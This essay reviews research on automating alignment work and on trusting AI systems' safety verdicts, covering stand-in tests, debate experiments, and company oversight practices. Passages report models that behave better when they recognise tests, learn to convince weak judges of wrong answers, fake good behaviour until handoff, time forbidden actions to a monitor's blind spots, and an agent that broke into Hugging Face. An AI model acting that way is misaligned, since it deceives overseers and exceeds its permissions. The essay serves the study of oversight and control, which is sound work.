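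Researchers can also test an AI on problems that people solved after its training data ends. Bowkis and colleagues propose giving an agent records from a finished project, such as meeting notes, early drafts and code, and asking it to continue the work. Researchers can then compare its progress with the human team's. Weaker models have older training data, so there is more finished research to test them on.

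This test comes closer than most to agenda choice, because the agent has to decide what to try next. But a finished project records only the path its researchers took, so an agent might score lower for choosing a better path or higher for following the fashion of the time. Projects that failed quietly rarely leave as good a record, so the tests would include too few cases where the right decision was to stop.

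Kirgis and colleagues combined the two substitutes by drawing questions from unpublished papers and having the papers' own authors grade the agents' answers. The agents failed clearly, so a test of this kind can tell good engineering from good judgment. Feldman and Karbasi ran a similar test in mathematics, giving GPT-5 their own unpublished conjectures. Neither team varied the oversight the AI received in training, so their results can't show how far its skill extends beyond what people checked.

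### The problem of validating a stand-in

An employer can check an aptitude test by waiting a few years to see whether the people who scored well did the job well. Developers cannot do this for safety verdicts because, as Bowkis and colleagues put it, "you cannot directly measure generalisation if you cannot evaluate performance on the true task." Even if an AI passes every one of these tests, somebody still has to argue that the tests predict good verdicts, and that argument is itself a fuzzy judgment.

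Skill at a stand-in task may not go with skill at the real one, or the two may go together during testing but not in use. Bowkis and colleagues worry less about the second problem, because developers can keep training the AI on data from its actual work. That seems right for work that people can grade, but continued training doesn't help much with the verdicts themselves.

In reply to the objection, Bowkis and colleagues propose learning to predict generalisation or getting better at grading the real task. To predict generalisation, they suggest trying many different stand-in tasks on weaker models and studying what goes on inside the models.

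Another answer, from Greenblatt and Stastny's proposal, is to use several very different kinds of test and see whether success on some predicts success on the others. If an AI trained only on physics and coding does well at forecasting and at continuing old research projects, it becomes more plausible that it will also do well at something nobody can grade. But people found a way to grade every kind of test in the set, and they have no such way to grade a safety verdict.

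The objection applies much less to failures. An AI that misjudges twenty questions with known answers probably also misjudges questions without known answers. So a company can use unvalidated stand-ins to reject an AI with some confidence, even if it can't use them to approve one.

### Clymer's argument from small steps

In *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025), Clymer responds to the worry that people who don't know how to solve alignment will train an AI to repeat their own bad ideas back to them. He calls this worry "garbage-in, garbage-out" and credits it to Yudkowsky and Wentworth. He thinks people can extend trust much further than this objection suggests.

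He proposes rewarding the AI for how it improves its beliefs, whether or not it agrees with the graders. Graders would look at how it responds to new evidence and whether it identifies the important uncertainties. To keep their opinions out of the grading, they would use questions on which they have no strong views, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment, and not questions such as whether guns should be legal. Developers would train several AIs under slightly different conditions and have them debate. To test this method, they could hold out everything written since 2020 and check whether the AIs forecast events better than people do and rediscover the main results of that period, including those in alignment research.

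The AI still has to get from tasks that people have graded to much longer ones that they can't grade. In an exchange with Yudkowsky, Clymer described doing this in small steps. Suppose developers have an AI that does three months of a trusted researcher's work as well as the researcher would. They ask it to build and check a successor that can do six months of work. That successor builds one that can do twelve months, and so on up to decades. Clymer did not expect companies to do exactly this. He used the example to show how trust could survive a long chain of successors.

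He has two main reasons for thinking it could. Each successor faces tasks only a little longer than those its predecessor checked, and he thinks an AI's conduct would be unlikely to change sharply over such a small step unless it had been faking good behaviour all along. He also expects the AIs to watch each other for signs of drift and repair it. He compares this to a ball in a bowl, which rolls back after a small push but falls out after a hard one. By his standard, the AIs need only do as well as human researchers would have done with the same time.

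The disagreement is largely about whether errors get repaired or pile up. Going from three months to 32 years takes seven doublings. If each doubling has a 3% chance (an invented figure) of introducing a fault that later AIs don't repair, the chance that all seven avoid such a fault is about 81%. If the AIs repair nearly everything, the number of doublings hardly matters. Developers could use finished research projects to observe the early doublings, but not the later ones.

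Yudkowsky objected that training an AI against a judge teaches it to find the judge's blind spots, and asked how to avoid this. Clymer replied that developers can train AIs to imitate how people improve their views over time, and can judge whether an AI responds to evidence as reasonably as the most reasonable humans do. This is plausible for a question about student loans but less clear for alignment, where Wentworth complained that models miss considerations nobody has mentioned. A grader who had missed the same considerations would see nothing wrong with the AI's response to the evidence.

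Another critic objected that several copies of an AI working for three months can't always match one working for six, because some thinking has to happen in order. The critic added that the research group Ought had tried roughly the same thing years earlier and that it did not work at all. Clymer conceded that the scheme was probably far from the best.

Another reader doubted that a sharp change in behaviour would require faking. If a kind, well-behaved musician were put in charge of a country's economy and made terrible decisions, nobody would conclude that the kindness was an act, because running an economy takes other skills. This is probably the most serious criticism for safety verdicts, because longer tasks are also different tasks. An AI on a three-month project can usually take the research question as given, but one that works for decades has to choose its own.

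Clymer's critics also asked what developers should do if they catch an AI planning to behave well until handoff. Training it not to have such thoughts might only teach it to hide them. One reply was that developers should discard that model, train a new one by a different method, and keep the detector out of training. This could still produce a model that happens to evade the detector, but more slowly than training against the detector would.

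### When an AI recognises a test

All of these tests assume that the AI behaves the same way during testing as in real use. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that an AI cuts corners on 10% of the tasks it thinks are real and on none of those it thinks are tests. If it recognises 80% of tests, developers will measure a rate of 2%. If a successor with the same habits recognises 95% of tests, they will measure 0.5% and mistake the drop for progress.

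In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research published results that raise this problem. They had tried training models not to act covertly, for example by breaking a rule and hiding it. In their test scenarios, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 model and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were probably in a test, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness made covert actions less common. So some of the improvement may have come from the models getting better at recognising tests. Those models are old now, and there is little reason to expect more capable ones to be worse at this.

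Greenblatt and Stastny point out that even an AI that isn't scheming can behave differently in a test if the test looks too unlike real use. For example, Dubiński and colleagues' models misbehaved on fishing trips but not on road trips, though they had no plan to deceive anyone.

An AI can recognise some of these tests more easily than others. A list of forecasting questions looks like an exam, and a small model with a planted fault looks like a laboratory exercise. Knowing that it is being tested could also distort the reliability curve. If the hardest cases look the most artificial, the AI may behave better on them than it otherwise would, and the curve will look flatter than it should. Trial projects are the least affected because they are real work.

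One of Clymer's critics thought that a fair test would require an AI that can't tell original research from work that people already know how to evaluate. Developers would have to withhold so much knowledge from it that it might be useless for many kinds of research. They could avoid some of this by picking a few projects at random after the AI has finished them and spending months reviewing each one. The AI couldn't tell while working which projects would be checked, although it might know that such reviews happen. This would catch only the faults that months of review can find.

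## Can checkable research help people check the rest?

An AI's proofs and experiments may show little about its judgment but still help people judge work that is harder to check. Suppose an automated alignment researcher writes a program that reads a safety memo and lists the assumptions that different pieces of its evidence have in common. The developers can plant shared assumptions in fifty old memos and count how many the program finds. If it finds most of them, they can use the program without trusting the AI that wrote it.

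### Carlsmith's plan

Carlsmith's plan for automating alignment research relies on this use of checkable work. He would start with empirical alignment research, the part he counts as normal science, and get AI systems to do it as well as the best human researchers. Those systems could then run far more experiments than people could.

He would use much of this extra research to improve evaluation. Some would go into scalable oversight, which uses AI help to extend what people can evaluate. The rest would go into the behavioural experiments and transparency tools he wants for evaluating an AI as an author. People would then use the improved methods to evaluate conceptual research, and could automate that research too.

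Current systems can do part of the empirical work. The agents did well at reducing ten kinds of misbehaviour in small models, but Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements would survive extended training on other tasks. They note that people have to keep adjusting the benchmarks as stronger models find them too easy. The agents that wrote papers for NeurIPS were poor at deciding what to try next, so for now people would have to supply much of the judgment even in the empirical stage.

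An automated researcher could test thousands of scalable oversight methods, including some that no human has thought of, on questions with known answers. Carlsmith admits that these experiments are harder to run on conceptual questions, which have few agreed answers. Somebody would have to judge whether a method that works on mathematics questions also works on safety verdicts. The experiments might also show that even the best methods don't help much. He doubts that a giant team of untrained online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even if they split up the task and listened to AIs debate it.

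He thinks better transparency tools could plausibly help quite a lot, though he is unsure how much. Researchers can test a claim about a particular feature inside a model, as they did with the one linked to emergent misalignment. The claim that a model contains no hidden aim anywhere is much harder to test, because the tools may miss one.

Before people rely on automated researchers for the later stages, they also have to decide whether those researchers are safe. Carlsmith accepts that this decision is partly a conceptual task, but he is cautiously optimistic that it won't require major conceptual advances or much AI help. If he is right, people would judge with the least help early on, when the systems are roughly as capable as they are. If the decision does need a lot of AI help, that help would have to come from systems that people don't yet know how to trust with it.

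The plan might work even if people discovered that the researchers were scheming. Carlsmith thinks people could still get useful empirical work out of them by checking it strictly enough and closing off the researchers' other ways of doing harm. He calls this prospect frightening, and would want to rely on such researchers only until their work made it possible to build systems that don't scheme.

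### Splitting up a safety question

Decomposition and debate are two of the best-known methods of scalable oversight. If a company wants to know whether its new coding agent can safely work overnight with nobody approving its actions, decomposition splits that question into smaller ones, which people or AI systems answer separately.

| Part of the question | How people could check the answer |
|---|---|
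| What could the agent damage with the access it has? | List its permissions and try them |
| How often does it exceed its permissions in tests? | Rerun the tests and count |
| How often does the monitoring system miss an attempt? | Plant attempts and count |
| Does the agent behave the same way outside tests? | Compare tests with records of real work, which settles only part of it |
| What does an experiment on a small model trained to misbehave show about this agent? | Think and argue |

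In a debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI. One argues that the agent is safe. The other might reply that the monitoring figure is worthless, because the monitor was trained on the same list of attempts that the testers later planted. The judge can settle this by comparing the training list with the test list, without reviewing the whole case.

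The hope is that a debater defending a false conclusion has to make a false claim somewhere, and that its opponent can lead the judge to it. Debate could also help with the omissions that worry Wentworth, because a debater rewarded for winning has a reason to point out gaps in the other side's case. But it can only point out gaps it has noticed, and two copies of the same model may miss the same ones.

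Bowkis and colleagues have two objections to using these methods on safety verdicts. One is that some parts still need judgment. The last question in the table is close to their example, and experts could easily disagree about the answer. Existing methods assume that a single person can answer each part clearly and correctly. Splitting the question still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research.

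People also make mistakes when they check the easy parts. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives guarantees for people who check an AI's claims in a series of rounds, but the guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. If each of twenty checks had an independent 2% chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one mistake would be about one in three.

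The other objection is that the parts are correlated, so people can't simply combine the answers. Suppose that in tests the agent tries something forbidden on 1% of nights and the monitor misses 10% of planted attempts. Multiplying the two gives an uncaught attempt on 0.1% of nights. But if the agent can tell when the monitor is likely to fail and only acts then, the figure is 1%. Both measurements could be accurate in either case. The company would also have to ask whether the agent times its attempts this way, which is harder to test than anything it measured.

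Debate breaks a claim into a chain of reasoning, so a debater can defeat the claim by showing that one necessary step is false. But the parts of a safety verdict are mostly probabilities that depend on one another, and Bowkis and colleagues think no existing method combines these satisfactorily.

One proposal is to have an AI periodically condense a large body of research into a few new studies. A second AI would see only the new studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original research, and the new studies would be scored on how well it did. People would have much less to read and fewer dependencies to trace. However, if the original studies shared a mistaken assumption, new studies that scored well would probably repeat it.

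### Experiments on debate and assisted judgment

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) tested debate and related methods on 507 people, using questions about scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to begin with a false belief about the topic. Participants chose between a true statement and a false one, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

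Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debates to 57.6% after, where guessing would give 50%. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, which would make the gain about 15 correct answers. When a single AI argued for one statement and answered people's questions, accuracy hardly changed, from 51.3% to 48.8%. When small groups voted after the debate, with confident people's votes counting for more, accuracy was 65.3%. People who said afterwards that they were at least 85% confident were right 75% of the time, so confidence was informative but too high.

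Weaker AI judges gained less from debate. With no false belief planted beforehand, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be chance. The researchers also had panels of AI judges discuss the question. When the judges were all copies of Claude Sonnet 4, those in the minority gave up their view more often when it was correct than when it was wrong. In panels of different models, they gave it up more often when it was wrong. This is a reason to be wary of a safety verdict that many copies of one model have discussed and approved.

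In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model answer a coding or logic problem, a critic argue for or against the answer, and a weaker model judge whether it was right. On three of five pairs of models, the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. On the other two it made no difference. Debate seems to help when the critic is better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge tests the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Further rounds of argument did not improve the results.

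The judge could test those claims because a critic of a program can supply an input that breaks it. A critic of a safety memo can sometimes point to something the judge can check, as with the two lists of attempts. But if the critic objects that a small model is a poor guide to a large one, the judge has no test to run.

Developers can also use debate to train a model. This is a harder test of debate because the model has many chances to find the judge's weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, did this at Google DeepMind with mathematics problems. A weaker model judged the answers, and the researchers kept the correct answers aside to measure accuracy. Without a critic, the model learned to convince the judge of wrong answers, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer.

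The best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the last two figures, and the weak-to-strong researchers also measured their results by the share of the gap closed. The stable judge matters more than the two extra points, because developers who have no answer key can't tell when to stop training.

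At first, the critic won almost every time by writing at great length, so the researchers limited its replies to 150 words. They expect debate training to teach models to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the models. The limit worked for mathematics, but 150 words leaves little room to explain why ten studies share an assumption.

Experiments on tasks closer to ordinary professional judgment are also encouraging, with some caveats. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant for reviewing a kind of court case, with 204 participants. The assistant made them faster and more accurate. They sometimes relied on it too much but caught most of its mistakes. The paper suggests looking for tasks on which people can verify an answer faster than they could produce it, which Leike originally bet would be true of alignment research.

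In *EduPanel* (2026), twelve experts rated teaching videos, then rated them again after seeing an AI panel's scores and explanations. Their average error fell by 0.14, from 0.87 to 0.73, but by only 0.05 to 0.10 when the researchers compared the ratings with references made without AI. The study also had no group that rated the videos twice without seeing the AI's output. The experts agreed with each other more after seeing the AI's scores. The researchers count this in the panel's favour, but the experts might have agreed more because they had all seen the same scores. If staff at an AI company all read the same AI analysis before giving their opinions on a new system, their agreement would be weaker evidence than it seemed.

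None of these experiments involved judging whether an AI system is safe, and AI companies do not appear to use the methods in their ordinary work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

### What testing leaves people to argue

Suppose AI systems invent a new alignment method, and a company accepts it because the resulting models pass tests that people designed. Nobody has to follow the AI's reasoning, but somebody still has to argue that a method that passes these tests is safe. The automated researcher may have tried thousands of methods and kept the one with the best scores, so whoever makes that argument has to explain why the search didn't just find a method that exploits the tests.

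The automated researcher, the tests and the rule for accepting a method together form a procedure that turns computing power into an AI system. People designed that procedure, so it needs the same kind of safety argument as a training method they wrote themselves. Automation can make the research much faster, but people still have to justify it.

If people do find a convincing argument, they may need less automation. For example, they might argue that any unsafe model would misbehave in some situation, and that their automated researcher would find that situation. They could then try training an AI only to search for such situations, which is a narrower job and easier to analyse. This won't always work, because some searches may need open-ended experiments.

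People could instead study the AI's reasoning about why its method is safe. That would mean judging conceptual arguments, so they should decide in advance what evidence they would accept and who would review it. Even evidence of danger could mislead them, because an AI looking for failures might construct a strange situation in which a mostly well-behaved model misbehaves, although nothing like it would ever come up in use.

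This difficulty matters less when the tests measure nearly what people care about. A method that reduces flattery in several kinds of realistic conversation needs only a modest argument beyond the test results. A method for preventing scheming needs a much stronger argument, because a scheming model would try to pass the tests.

### Who gives safety verdicts now

People at the leading AI companies still set the overall research direction and make the final decisions on consequential steps such as deployment, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from Apollo Research. These people include chief executives, chief scientists and members of safety committees.

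The report's summary goes further and says that companies are increasingly handing safety assessments and deployment decisions to AI agents. It bases this on Anthropic's estimate that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work. But leading a research project is different from deciding whether a system is safe, and the body of the report describes decision-making as the function companies have handed over least.

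AI systems do much of the work behind safety decisions. According to Pistillo and colleagues, AI agents generate the data and environments for testing new models, then summarise, filter and analyse the results. Anthropic's AI monitors flag one or two in every thousand records of agent activity, or roughly 100,000 a week, and people review about 50 of the flagged records each week. OpenAI's figures imply that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding agents' sessions go on to further review. A person who signs a safety verdict on this basis depends heavily on what the AI systems passed on.

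Some of the evidence comes from staff surveys, such as the one in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 about employees' use of the model. Bowkis and colleagues point out that companies could implicitly form a safety verdict from such surveys. Employees see how a model behaves in ordinary work, so their answers may well reveal overselling or carelessness, but are less likely to reveal how it would behave in a rare situation where it could do serious harm.

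Outside evaluators have begun to examine some of this from inside the companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes two such visits. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They could not question the model involved, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

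Both visits were useful, but neither produced an independent verdict on whether a model was aligned. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Charnock and colleagues want the assessments to run continuously, cover alignment throughout a model's development, and produce detailed public reports at least every three months. The evaluators would still need good tests, and Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment evaluations recently failed to distinguish ordinary production models from models deliberately trained to be misaligned.

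### Keeping the verdict while handing over other work

People currently trust AI systems with some tasks and keep others for themselves. In Redwood Research's post on deferring to AIs, Ryan Greenblatt treats such reliance as a matter of degree. If the AIs were safe to rely on for everything except strategic choices, people could keep making those choices until later systems were ready. They could also keep some ability to stop the AIs from doing harm, even if this wouldn't work against the worst kind of scheming.

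However, a formal right to decide may give people little real control. *Types of Handoff to AIs*, a draft from the AI Futures Project, separates handing over trust from handing over decisions. People hand over trust when they rely on AIs not to betray them, even though the AIs could. They hand over decisions when the AIs decide in practice, even if a person formally approves. The draft compares this to a child king whose vizier runs the kingdom. A commenter adds the case of a president who makes every decision himself but relies on briefings written by an AI. A company's safety committee could end up in the same position if AI agents ran the tests, chose which results the committee saw and wrote the memo.

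Keeping decisions with people also slows research, and the delay takes up a larger share of the time as the rest of the work speeds up. Suppose a round of research takes ten days, eight of which AI systems can take over and two of which people need for decisions. If the AIs do their part a hundred times faster, the round takes just over two days, almost all of it spent on human decisions. Cutting the human part to one day would then shorten the round by nearly half, compared with a tenth before the speedup. Pistillo and colleagues expect this pressure to push companies into handing decisions to AIs too, especially if they think an early lead could become permanent. They cite Anthropic's report that Claude's sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input.

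Greenblatt thinks that AIs about as capable as the best human experts might work more than thirty times as fast as people. At that speed, a committee that takes a month to decide could hold up two and a half years of AI work. If a rival is about to release something dangerous, the delay could do more harm than a somewhat less careful decision. He therefore thinks people should move to full reliance on the AIs once they can keep improving their successors, but he would much prefer more time first.

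The AI Futures Project draft predicts that powerful people will trust AIs too early but let them make decisions too late. They might let AIs run their own data centres and improve themselves, while slowing down useful work by requiring human approval that adds little. The draft's writers aren't confident about this, and note that people might reasonably refuse to let even trustworthy AIs make decisions. A nonprofit's board, for example, might turn down an honest candidate for chief executive because she would take the organisation in a direction it doesn't want.

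The argument about delay also assumes that the AIs would decide well. In a comment on the draft, Greenblatt suggests that a lack of wisdom or honest effort may be a larger obstacle in practice than AIs seeking power for their own ends. In that case, letting the AIs decide sooner would just lead to bad decisions sooner.

People can also reduce the delay while still giving the safety verdict themselves. Carlsmith points out that automated research can continue while people evaluate it, with people stepping in only when they find a problem. That would work for most of the experiments behind a verdict. The company would have to wait for people only before the few decisions that are hard to reverse, such as whether to deploy the next system or let it start training its successor.
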